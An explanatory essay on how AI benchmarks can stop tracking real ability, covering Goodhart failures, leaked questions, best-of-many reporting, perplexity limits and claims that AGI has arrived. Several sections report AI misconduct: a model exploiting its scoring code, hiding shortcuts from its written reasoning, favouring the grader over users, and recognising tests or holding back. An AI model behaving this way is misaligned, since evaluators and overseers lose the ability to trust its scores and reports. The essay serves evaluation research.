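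METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, models that scored better on programming tests also helped researchers build better models. That would be a result outside the tests, even though METR used benchmarks to measure its size.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double:

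1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power doesn't speed up, methods have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
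3. The easiest improvements run out sooner when research moves faster. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at a speedup of about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which seems to match the estimate of 10. But Cotra describes that estimate as very uncertain, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from a more concrete figure, that Anthropic's contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as before AI. He found that, under standard economic assumptions, this implied that coding agents alone sped up individual researchers by more than 2 times. The two estimates are compatible, but the gap between 2 and 10 shows that outsiders can conclude little from counts of code or impressions of speed.

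### Why some scores predict results better than others

Part of the explanation is that some answers are easier to check. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check results and provide the scores for reinforcement learning. It warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Checkable answers also help evaluators when the same check applies outside the test. A proof that the Lean proof checker accepts is also correct outside the test, but a maintainer may still reject a code change that passes its tests.

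It also helps if the task is self-contained. The Riemann hypothesis takes a paragraph to state, and a newcomer can work on the same problem as an expert. A research task at OpenAI may depend on knowing about last week's failed experiment or a colleague's unwritten plan. An agent without that information can fail even if it has the necessary skill.

The cases also differ in how many failures people can tolerate. In mathematics, people can use the best of a model's many attempts, but the model's usefulness in everyday work depends on how often it does well.

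OpenAI's results don't fit a simple rule that AI does better on tasks whose answers are easy to check. EconoTimes reports that the company's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A program can test whether serving code works and how fast it runs, while deciding whether a training run looks unhealthy seems to need more judgment. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, or required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems.

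Medical researchers deal with this kind of uncertainty by comparing many trials to see whether the drugs that improved a surrogate most also improved patients' health most. AI companies could do the same across model releases by recording how much each new model raised benchmark scores and how much it raised the share of real tasks that agents finished without help. The tasks would need to be comparable across releases, which they aren't in OpenAI's current figures. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies regularly publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research, and those reports would be a good place for this comparison.

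## Noticing when a test stops pointing at the goal

A benchmark that matches real work well when evaluators first check it can match it badly a year later. Developers use scores to decide which models to release and how to train the next ones, and this changes what a high score means, even if nobody cheats.

### How much of a high score is real

Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability and an error. The error covers luck with the questions and anything else that moves the score without changing the ability. Measure both from the average model, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that they are independent and follow the normal bell curve. The expected ability of a model that scores u is then:

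E(ability | score = u) = u × σ²(ability) / (σ²(ability) + σ²(error))

Each σ² is a variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts ability from score, which equals the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of ability, that covariance equals the variance of ability.

If ability and luck contribute equally to the variance in scores, a model that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than the average model. It should score about 10 points above average on a fresh test of the same kind, because high scorers tend to be both able and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over.

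The fraction of a high score that is real can fall while the test stays the same. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and error has one of 5, the fraction is 80%. If some developers start training hard for the test and others don't, the error might grow to 20 points, and the fraction would drop to 20%. It also drops when models become more alike. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, with the original error of 5, only 14% of a lead is real.

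Under these assumptions, selection inflates the scores, but a higher score still indicates more ability, however high it gets.

### When a few errors are enormous

When errors follow a bell curve, enormous ones almost never occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens when they are less rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. So if a test score is ability plus error, and error has a much heavier tail than ability, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error.

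Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, under some technical conditions, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns average ability to what it would be without selection. If the error has a light enough tail and is independent of ability, expected ability keeps rising, provided ability has no upper limit.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Ability and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1, and one model in a thousand has found a flaw in the scoring program that adds 10 to its score:

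| Evaluator keeps models that score above | Their average ability if no model has the exploit | Their average ability if 1 in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

Raising the passing score helps up to about 3. Beyond that, models that don't exploit the test drop out while those that do still pass, and at 6 nearly every model that passes exploits the test and has average ability. A fixed bonus of 10 isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but over this range it does the same damage as a heavy-tailed one.

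Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. They scored tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But their reassuring theorem assumes that error is independent of ability, which they think is probably false in practice.

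In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak case, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong case, where it harms the goal. They prove that which case applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

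- Regressional failure comes from the ordinary gap between proxy and goal, as in the formula above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In AI, the model at the top of a leaderboard is usually there partly by luck.
- Extremal failure happens when selection pushes a system into a range where the usual relation no longer holds. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments in which training a language model against an imperfect reward model eventually made its answers worse, once training had moved it too far from its starting point.
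- Causal failure happens when proxy and goal share a cause, so that raising one does nothing for the other, as with the heart drugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
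- Adversarial failure happens when someone, or the AI system itself, manipulates the proxy. A model that alters the program scoring it is an example.

The 2022 experiments used models too weak to use adversarial strategies, and the paper warned that its results might not hold for stronger models, which now exist.

Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't stop a model from tampering with the scorer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns against inferring the kind of failure from its symptoms. A score that has stopped matching real work could result from any of the four, so evaluators have to find out how the score went up.

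### Leaked questions and look-alike practice

A model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Benchmark questions get into training data when people post them online, a problem researchers call contamination. If a model can answer 60% of the questions without having seen them but has memorised a quarter of the test, it will score 70%, because it gets full marks on the memorised quarter and 60% on the rest.

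Evaluators can check for a leak by writing new questions to the same specification and seeing whether the score falls to 60%. The new questions might just be harder, so evaluators should also give both sets to models trained before either existed. Those models can't have seen any of the questions, so a lower score on the new set would point to difficulty rather than a leak.

Both sets of questions have to be large. With 400 questions in each, the 95% margin on that 10-point difference is about 7 points. With 50 in each, the margin is about 19 points, and the leak could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI's comparison of the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and could not see used even fewer questions, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

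In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) used a different check on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They gave models a bug's description but no access to the software, and asked which file contained the bug. The best accuracy was 76% on the benchmark's problems and 53% on problems from projects outside the benchmark. A model shouldn't be able to do this so well without having seen the project. But the benchmark draws on popular projects, and a programmer who knew one of them well could also guess the file, so the 23-point gap may come partly from familiarity with the code rather than from memorised answers.

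The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a program generates at the moment of use, and private test sets under strict access controls. These measures stop a model from memorising the questions, but a developer can still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind.

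METR's time-horizon tasks were vulnerable to such training in 2025. METR had published descriptions of its software tasks, and only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models were then improving. A developer could have ordered similar practice tasks from a contractor. It could have done so without trying to raise its METR results, because many of the tasks involved cybersecurity and machine learning, and developers wanted models to improve at these for commercial reasons anyway.

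This kind of training can produce real skill, so a fresh set of similar questions won't reveal the training. Evaluators have to change the test in steps, starting with the wording and numbers, then the format, then the kind of task. Suppose training raises scores by 20 points on the benchmark, 18 on a reworded version, and 3 on a different test of the same ability. The model has learned more than the exact questions, but most of what it learned is specific to that kind of task.

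### The best of many submissions

A developer can also gain points by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If the versions are equally able, the differences between their scores are all error, so the real share of the winner's lead is zero under the formula. Yet the highest of 5 such versions scores on average 1.2 standard errors above their true level, and the highest of 27 scores 2.0 above it. On a test with a standard error of 3 points, choosing the best of 27 versions adds an average of 6 points without any improvement in ability.

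*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's versions differed from one another, so picking the top scorer probably gained some real quality as well as luck, but a published score doesn't show how much came from each.

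The organiser can fix this with little effort by running the chosen version once more, on questions or voters that played no part in the choice, and reporting that second result along with the number of versions tried.

### Exploiting the scorer

Some models raise their scores by exploiting the scoring program. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at its general software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one task, where o3 was supposed to make a program faster, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it as its own.

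These counts come from particular tasks, and Ulurmak and Kurban caution against using such cases to estimate how often models cheat in general. But the counts do show that a test's layout can greatly change the rate of cheating. One remedy is to move the scoring code out of the model's reach. Another is to read transcripts of the runs, especially those with surprisingly high scores, since nearly all the exploiters in the invented example above had such scores.

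Reasoning models often discuss shortcuts openly in these transcripts, which makes their written reasoning valuable to evaluators but also easy to ruin. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

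Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated how much the penalty reduced cheating. That count had tracked cheating reasonably well until training began to push it down. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To check whether a transcript is still informative, evaluators can look for shortcuts in the finished work and count how many the model mentioned in the transcript.

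### Learning what the grader wants

Catching individual exploits doesn't reveal whether a model has a general tendency to aim for the score. In most training, what the grader rewards and what the user wants are nearly the same, so a model behaves the same way whichever one it aims for.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, tested whether a model acts to satisfy its grader or its users and developers. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

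The result comes from one run without safety training, so it can't show how strong the tendency is in models that people use. But reinforcement learning has also raised scores on many benchmarks, and if it strengthens the habit of pleasing the grader, scores will become less reliable wherever a grader misses something that users care about. The maintainers who rejected half of the code that had passed its tests cared about things the tests missed.

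### Recognising a test

A model that behaves differently when tested can mislead evaluators even if the questions are new and the scorer is secure. It must first detect the test, and may then work more carefully than it would for a customer or underperform to hide an ability.

*Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from AI companies' safety reports. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of test runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the real-world sessions that the tests imitated. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the figure was 33.8% of samples. The companies used different tests, so we can't use these figures to rank Astra against Fable, but the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% suggests that Astra could often tell an imitated session from a real one.

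Counting how often models mention being tested is a poor way to track whether they recognize tests over time. In figures that Iyer attributes to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while recognition when testers asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. An evaluator who counted only the spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the tests were becoming more convincing. Iyer also reports that Astra could control what appeared in its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for GPT-5.5, so a model like Astra not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

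Asking a model afterwards whether a session was a test may itself suggest that it was. Testers can allow for this by asking the same question about real sessions and counting how often the model wrongly calls them tests.

A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently, just as a student may answer an exam question exactly as they would at work. To measure the effect of recognition on results, evaluators need pairs of tasks that differ only in how much they look like a test. If a model succeeds equally often on both, recognition hasn't distorted the score. Distortion is a greater concern in tests of honesty or caution than in mathematics, where a model can't produce a correct proof just because it recognises a test. But a low score in mathematics could still come from a model that was holding back.

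### A proposal to limit perplexity

All these problems arise when developers want a higher score. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using a measure of progress to limit AI development. That would give companies a reason to want a lower score.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

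Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked prediction loss since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and when it reached about 0.76, models began to solve open mathematical problems. This drop means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

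Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Loss has several advantages as a measure. The model can't have memorised the text, because it is private, and there is no scoring program to exploit and no pass mark. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also picks up improvements in method, which a limit on computing power would miss.

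Anthropic's chief science officer disagreed with using it alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

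| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. Someone who followed only that graph would have missed most of the progress in a period when OpenAI's total on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale more than doubled.

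In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best of those models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially once a limit had pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

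Kaplan expects that push and considers it dangerous because reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

His remaining objection is that a company could easily make its loss worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable.

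A much subtler version would also work. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives those tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of one half. Its average loss rises by 0.02, which is most of the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3. An auditor would spot a missing letter. But companies have legitimate reasons to change how they divide text into tokens or what they train a model to predict, and it may be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming.

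Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think auditors would notice blatant gaming, and they see the limit's failure to account for later training as a reason to add more limits rather than reject this one. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit barred them from using. Progress could then jump if a company broke the limit or the industry relaxed it.

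Pachocki concedes that the measure ignores advances outside pretraining and that scores are hard to compare across companies. Each company uses its own code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI has no equivalent at Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues believe that an outside body could build a shared set of text without much trouble. It would have to keep the text secret, as Epoch AI does with its mathematics problems for the same reason.

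He also concedes that nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.76 of loss a better model could remove. It couldn't remove all of it, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. Perplexity can therefore show whether pretraining is improving, but not how much more it could improve.

The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki wants perplexity used alongside other measurements, and Kaplan wants to add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan thinks loss roughly indicates the least a model can do but is a poor guide to the most it can do. Under a limit, a company would gain nothing by faking a lower loss, so a reported fall would be believable evidence of a stronger model. An unchanged loss would be much less informative,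 because later training could be raising capability in ways the loss doesn't capture, or the company could be gaming the measure. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors within the companies to check the figures for models that nobody else can test.

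## Weighing a claim that the goal has been reached

In September 2026, executives at two companies said that artificial general intelligence had arrived, or might have. That is much harder to check than a loss figure, which auditors can verify, or a score on a public benchmark, which anyone with access to the model can rerun.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he referred to a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

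Brockman was less definite about Astra in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that it hadn't happened that way.

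His colleagues gave other answers. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI. He expected the company to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. Around the same time, chief research officer Mark Chen said the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

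On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026), but his September post didn't mention that test.

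Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He does, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false. Still, Marcus's first reaction, quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance.

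The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, responded to both executives on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to robot students. It found evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but no direct evaluation of Astra on others.

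### Astra's uneven scores

The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes dozens of results. These are some of the highest and lowest:

| Test | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 100% | 78.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% |
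| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| ExploitBench, using flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| GeneBench Pro (science) | 37.1% | 32.3% |

The announcement gives no human scores for AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4% could be better or worse than a competent employee's score. Astra's results therefore don't establish that it is nearly perfect at mathematics but poor at office work.

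The two ExploitBench results are more revealing because both measure the same kind of work. OpenAI built the newer version in case models had already seen the older flaws during training. Astra scored 61 points lower on the newer version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73 points lower. Prior exposure may have inflated the scores on the older version, though the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

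OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so the scores in the Astra column may come from different settings. Someone who uses Astra at one setting won't necessarily get all of those results.

The announcement also weakens the case that Astra in particular reached the goal. Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Three Claude models scored higher, with Claude Fable 5.1 reaching 65.7. If broad benchmark performance is the standard, the case for those models is at least as strong.

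### How the verdict changes with the definition

Under some definitions, general intelligence arrived years before Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions. In his view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

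Applying different definitions to Astra gives different answers:

| What the definition requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Open-ended ability at any level of skill | Yes, but so did earlier models |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | The scores don't establish it, and they leave out manual work |
| Matching a well-educated adult in every mental ability | Partly depends on whether written notes count as long-term memory |
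| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | It did so in one set of games, which says little about other skills |
| Creating a $1 billion company | Nobody has shown that it can |

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in June 2026 that a vague definition of the goal matters little when the goal is far off and more as it gets closer. If machines will meet the loosest definition of AGI in 20 years and the strictest in 25, a forecast of "20 to 25 years" is useful whichever definition people prefer. Twenty years later, the same five-year difference will leave people disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived.

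### The case for and the case against

The case for Astra rests mainly on its breadth. It beat the human baseline for efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games. It also laid out a circuit board, filled in a draft tax return and helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous bound of 240.

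A general intelligence doesn't have to be excellent at everything. Forrester argues that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level and that independent critics keep raising the standard. This is partly fair, because almost no human could pass every test that people now propose for machines.

Other researchers object to how Astra gets its results. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for many years, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the entire internet. He said it would read far less than people do and still learn and reason better. A machine that learned only as efficiently as a person would fail that standard.

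Ben Goertzel, whose doubts about partial tests are described earlier, has used Astra and says it does only things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A machine that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions of AGI, but he was describing only the tasks he had given it.

Memory may be the most important point in dispute. OpenAI's coding software now lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system remembers through notes or through changes to the model itself, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would call such notes a workaround. An evaluator could test the disagreement by giving Astra the same job for six weeks and checking whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

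Financial markets offer another kind of evidence. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10%, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far below that. He also cited a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases. These figures suggest that investors don't expect an economic transformation soon. But investors can be wrong, and a machine could match an ordinary adult's abilities without transforming the economy.

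On this evidence, the claim holds if AGI means only breadth, but by that definition Astra was not the first. The published results don't support the claim under the definition in OpenAI's charter. They show a very capable system that is better than people at some kinds of valuable work, but far fewer than most.

### A procedure for judging a claim

A judge can avoid many of the mistakes in the September debate by working in this order:

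1. Fix the definition before looking at the results. Huang had a definition in March that somebody could have tested, and his September post ignored it.
2. List what nobody has tested. For Astra, that list would include manual work and months of learning on the job.
3. Keep each system's results separate.
4. Count tests that nearly always agree as one test.
5. Ask how often a system that falls short of the goal would pass anyway.

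People on both sides broke the third rule. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Halperin argued that AGI hadn't arrived and described an experiment in which GPT-5.6 moved his playlists between music services. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The experiment provides little evidence about Astra because it tested a different model.

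### What a pass is worth

To see why the last two steps matter, suppose a company announces that its new system can do any desk job as well as an experienced professional. The judge thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true, then gives the system a broad test of office work. A system that had reached the goal would have a 95% chance of passing, but one that hadn't would still have a 60% chance, because developers have practised on similar tasks.

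Imagine 1,000 such announcements. In 100 of them the claim is true, and 95 of those systems pass. In the other 900 it is false, and 540 pass. That makes 635 passes, of which 95 come from systems that have reached the goal:

P(goal reached | pass) = 95 / 635 ≈ 15%

Of the 365 systems that fail, 5 have reached the goal, so a failure lowers the probability that a system has reached it to about 1%. The test is much more useful for detecting false claims than for confirming true ones.

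A pass means more if systems that fall short rarely manage it:

| Chance that a system short of the goal passes | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.6% |

This explains an apparent contradiction in ARC Prize's statements. In April, when models could barely play its new games, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from 458 human participants and stated, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." In September, after Astra scored almost perfectly, ARC Prize repeated its earlier warning that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Both positions are reasonable if any general intelligence should be able to win the games but some narrower systems can too.

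If failing a test is strong evidence that a model is not AGI, passing it must be at least slight evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a lesser system was to pass. Judges should write down their estimate of this beforehand, because after a surprising success it is easy to decide that the test was never very hard. Sometimes that is true, but a judge who concludes it should have evidence, such as a transcript in which the model exploited a flaw in the test.

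An unsuitable harness can also make a failure less informative. Suppose it would cause a system that had reached the goal to fail three times in ten. With the other numbers unchanged, a failure would lower the probability that the goal has been reached from 10% to about 8%, rather than to 1%.

Suppose the company reports passes on ten tests. A single pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. If the tests were independent, ten passes would raise the probability from 10% to 92%. If the tests were so similar that any system passing one would pass them all, ten passes would raise it only to 15%, the same as one pass.

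Most collections of benchmarks lie between these extremes, and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 suggests a good deal of repetition. If systems that fall short of the goal tend to pass the same tests, a long list of high scores adds much less evidence than its length implies.

### A bet on ten tasks

Some people have tried to agree in advance on what would count as success. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms of a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

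Brundage can lose ten times as much as he can win, so he would break even on average only if AI had about a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000/22,000). The bet therefore shows how confident he was as well as what he expected.

The tasks include following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. They vary so much that one narrow skill is less likely to be enough. But the judges will have to decide what "Oscar-calibre" means, and whether different systems can each contribute some of the eight successes, since the terms refer to "AI systems" in the plural. In a separate forecast that appears in *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus used the stricter test of a single system, predicting that none would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

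Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. If so, passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing would be almost no evidence against it. Suppose a system with the general ability of an ordinary adult had a 10% chance of passing, and a less general system had a 1% chance. If the probability that a system had general intelligence was 10% before the test, a pass would raise it to 53%, while a failure would lower it only to 9%. The office-work test in the invented case had the opposite weakness, since passing it was only weak evidence of general intelligence.

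### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake. According to Huxiu, under their original agreement Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The purpose was to stop one company from owning something so important. But the contract never clearly defined AGI, and the board had an interest in the result.

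The companies changed the arrangement several times:

- In 2023 they added a financial trigger, which depended on a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion.
- In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI.
- In April 2026 they replaced the triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI announces AGI.

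Each solution dealt with a different weakness. Accountants can measure profit, but profit depends on prices and competition as well as on what a machine can do. A panel stops the board from judging its own claim, but its members would still have needed a definition. With so much money involved, the losing side would have had a strong reason to dispute their choice.

A fixed date avoids the problem because everyone will agree on when 2032 arrives. But the clause no longer serves its original purpose, since Microsoft's rights don't depend on how powerful the technology becomes. Huxiu declines to guess at the companies' motives, and there could be many commercial reasons for the change. Brockman's remarks in September had no effect on the contract.

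### Thresholds that leave out the end state

AI companies have also written rules that apply when a model reaches some narrower threshold. Anthropic's safety policy, as of the version that took effect in July 2026, includes one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the rule applies if Anthropic observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that AI is the cause rather than an increase in computing power or other inputs.

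You can apply this threshold without defining general intelligence. A system could meet it by being extremely good at AI research, even if it couldn't make coffee or tell a joke. The threshold is also closer to what worries many people about AGI, that AI might improve faster than anyone can make it safe.

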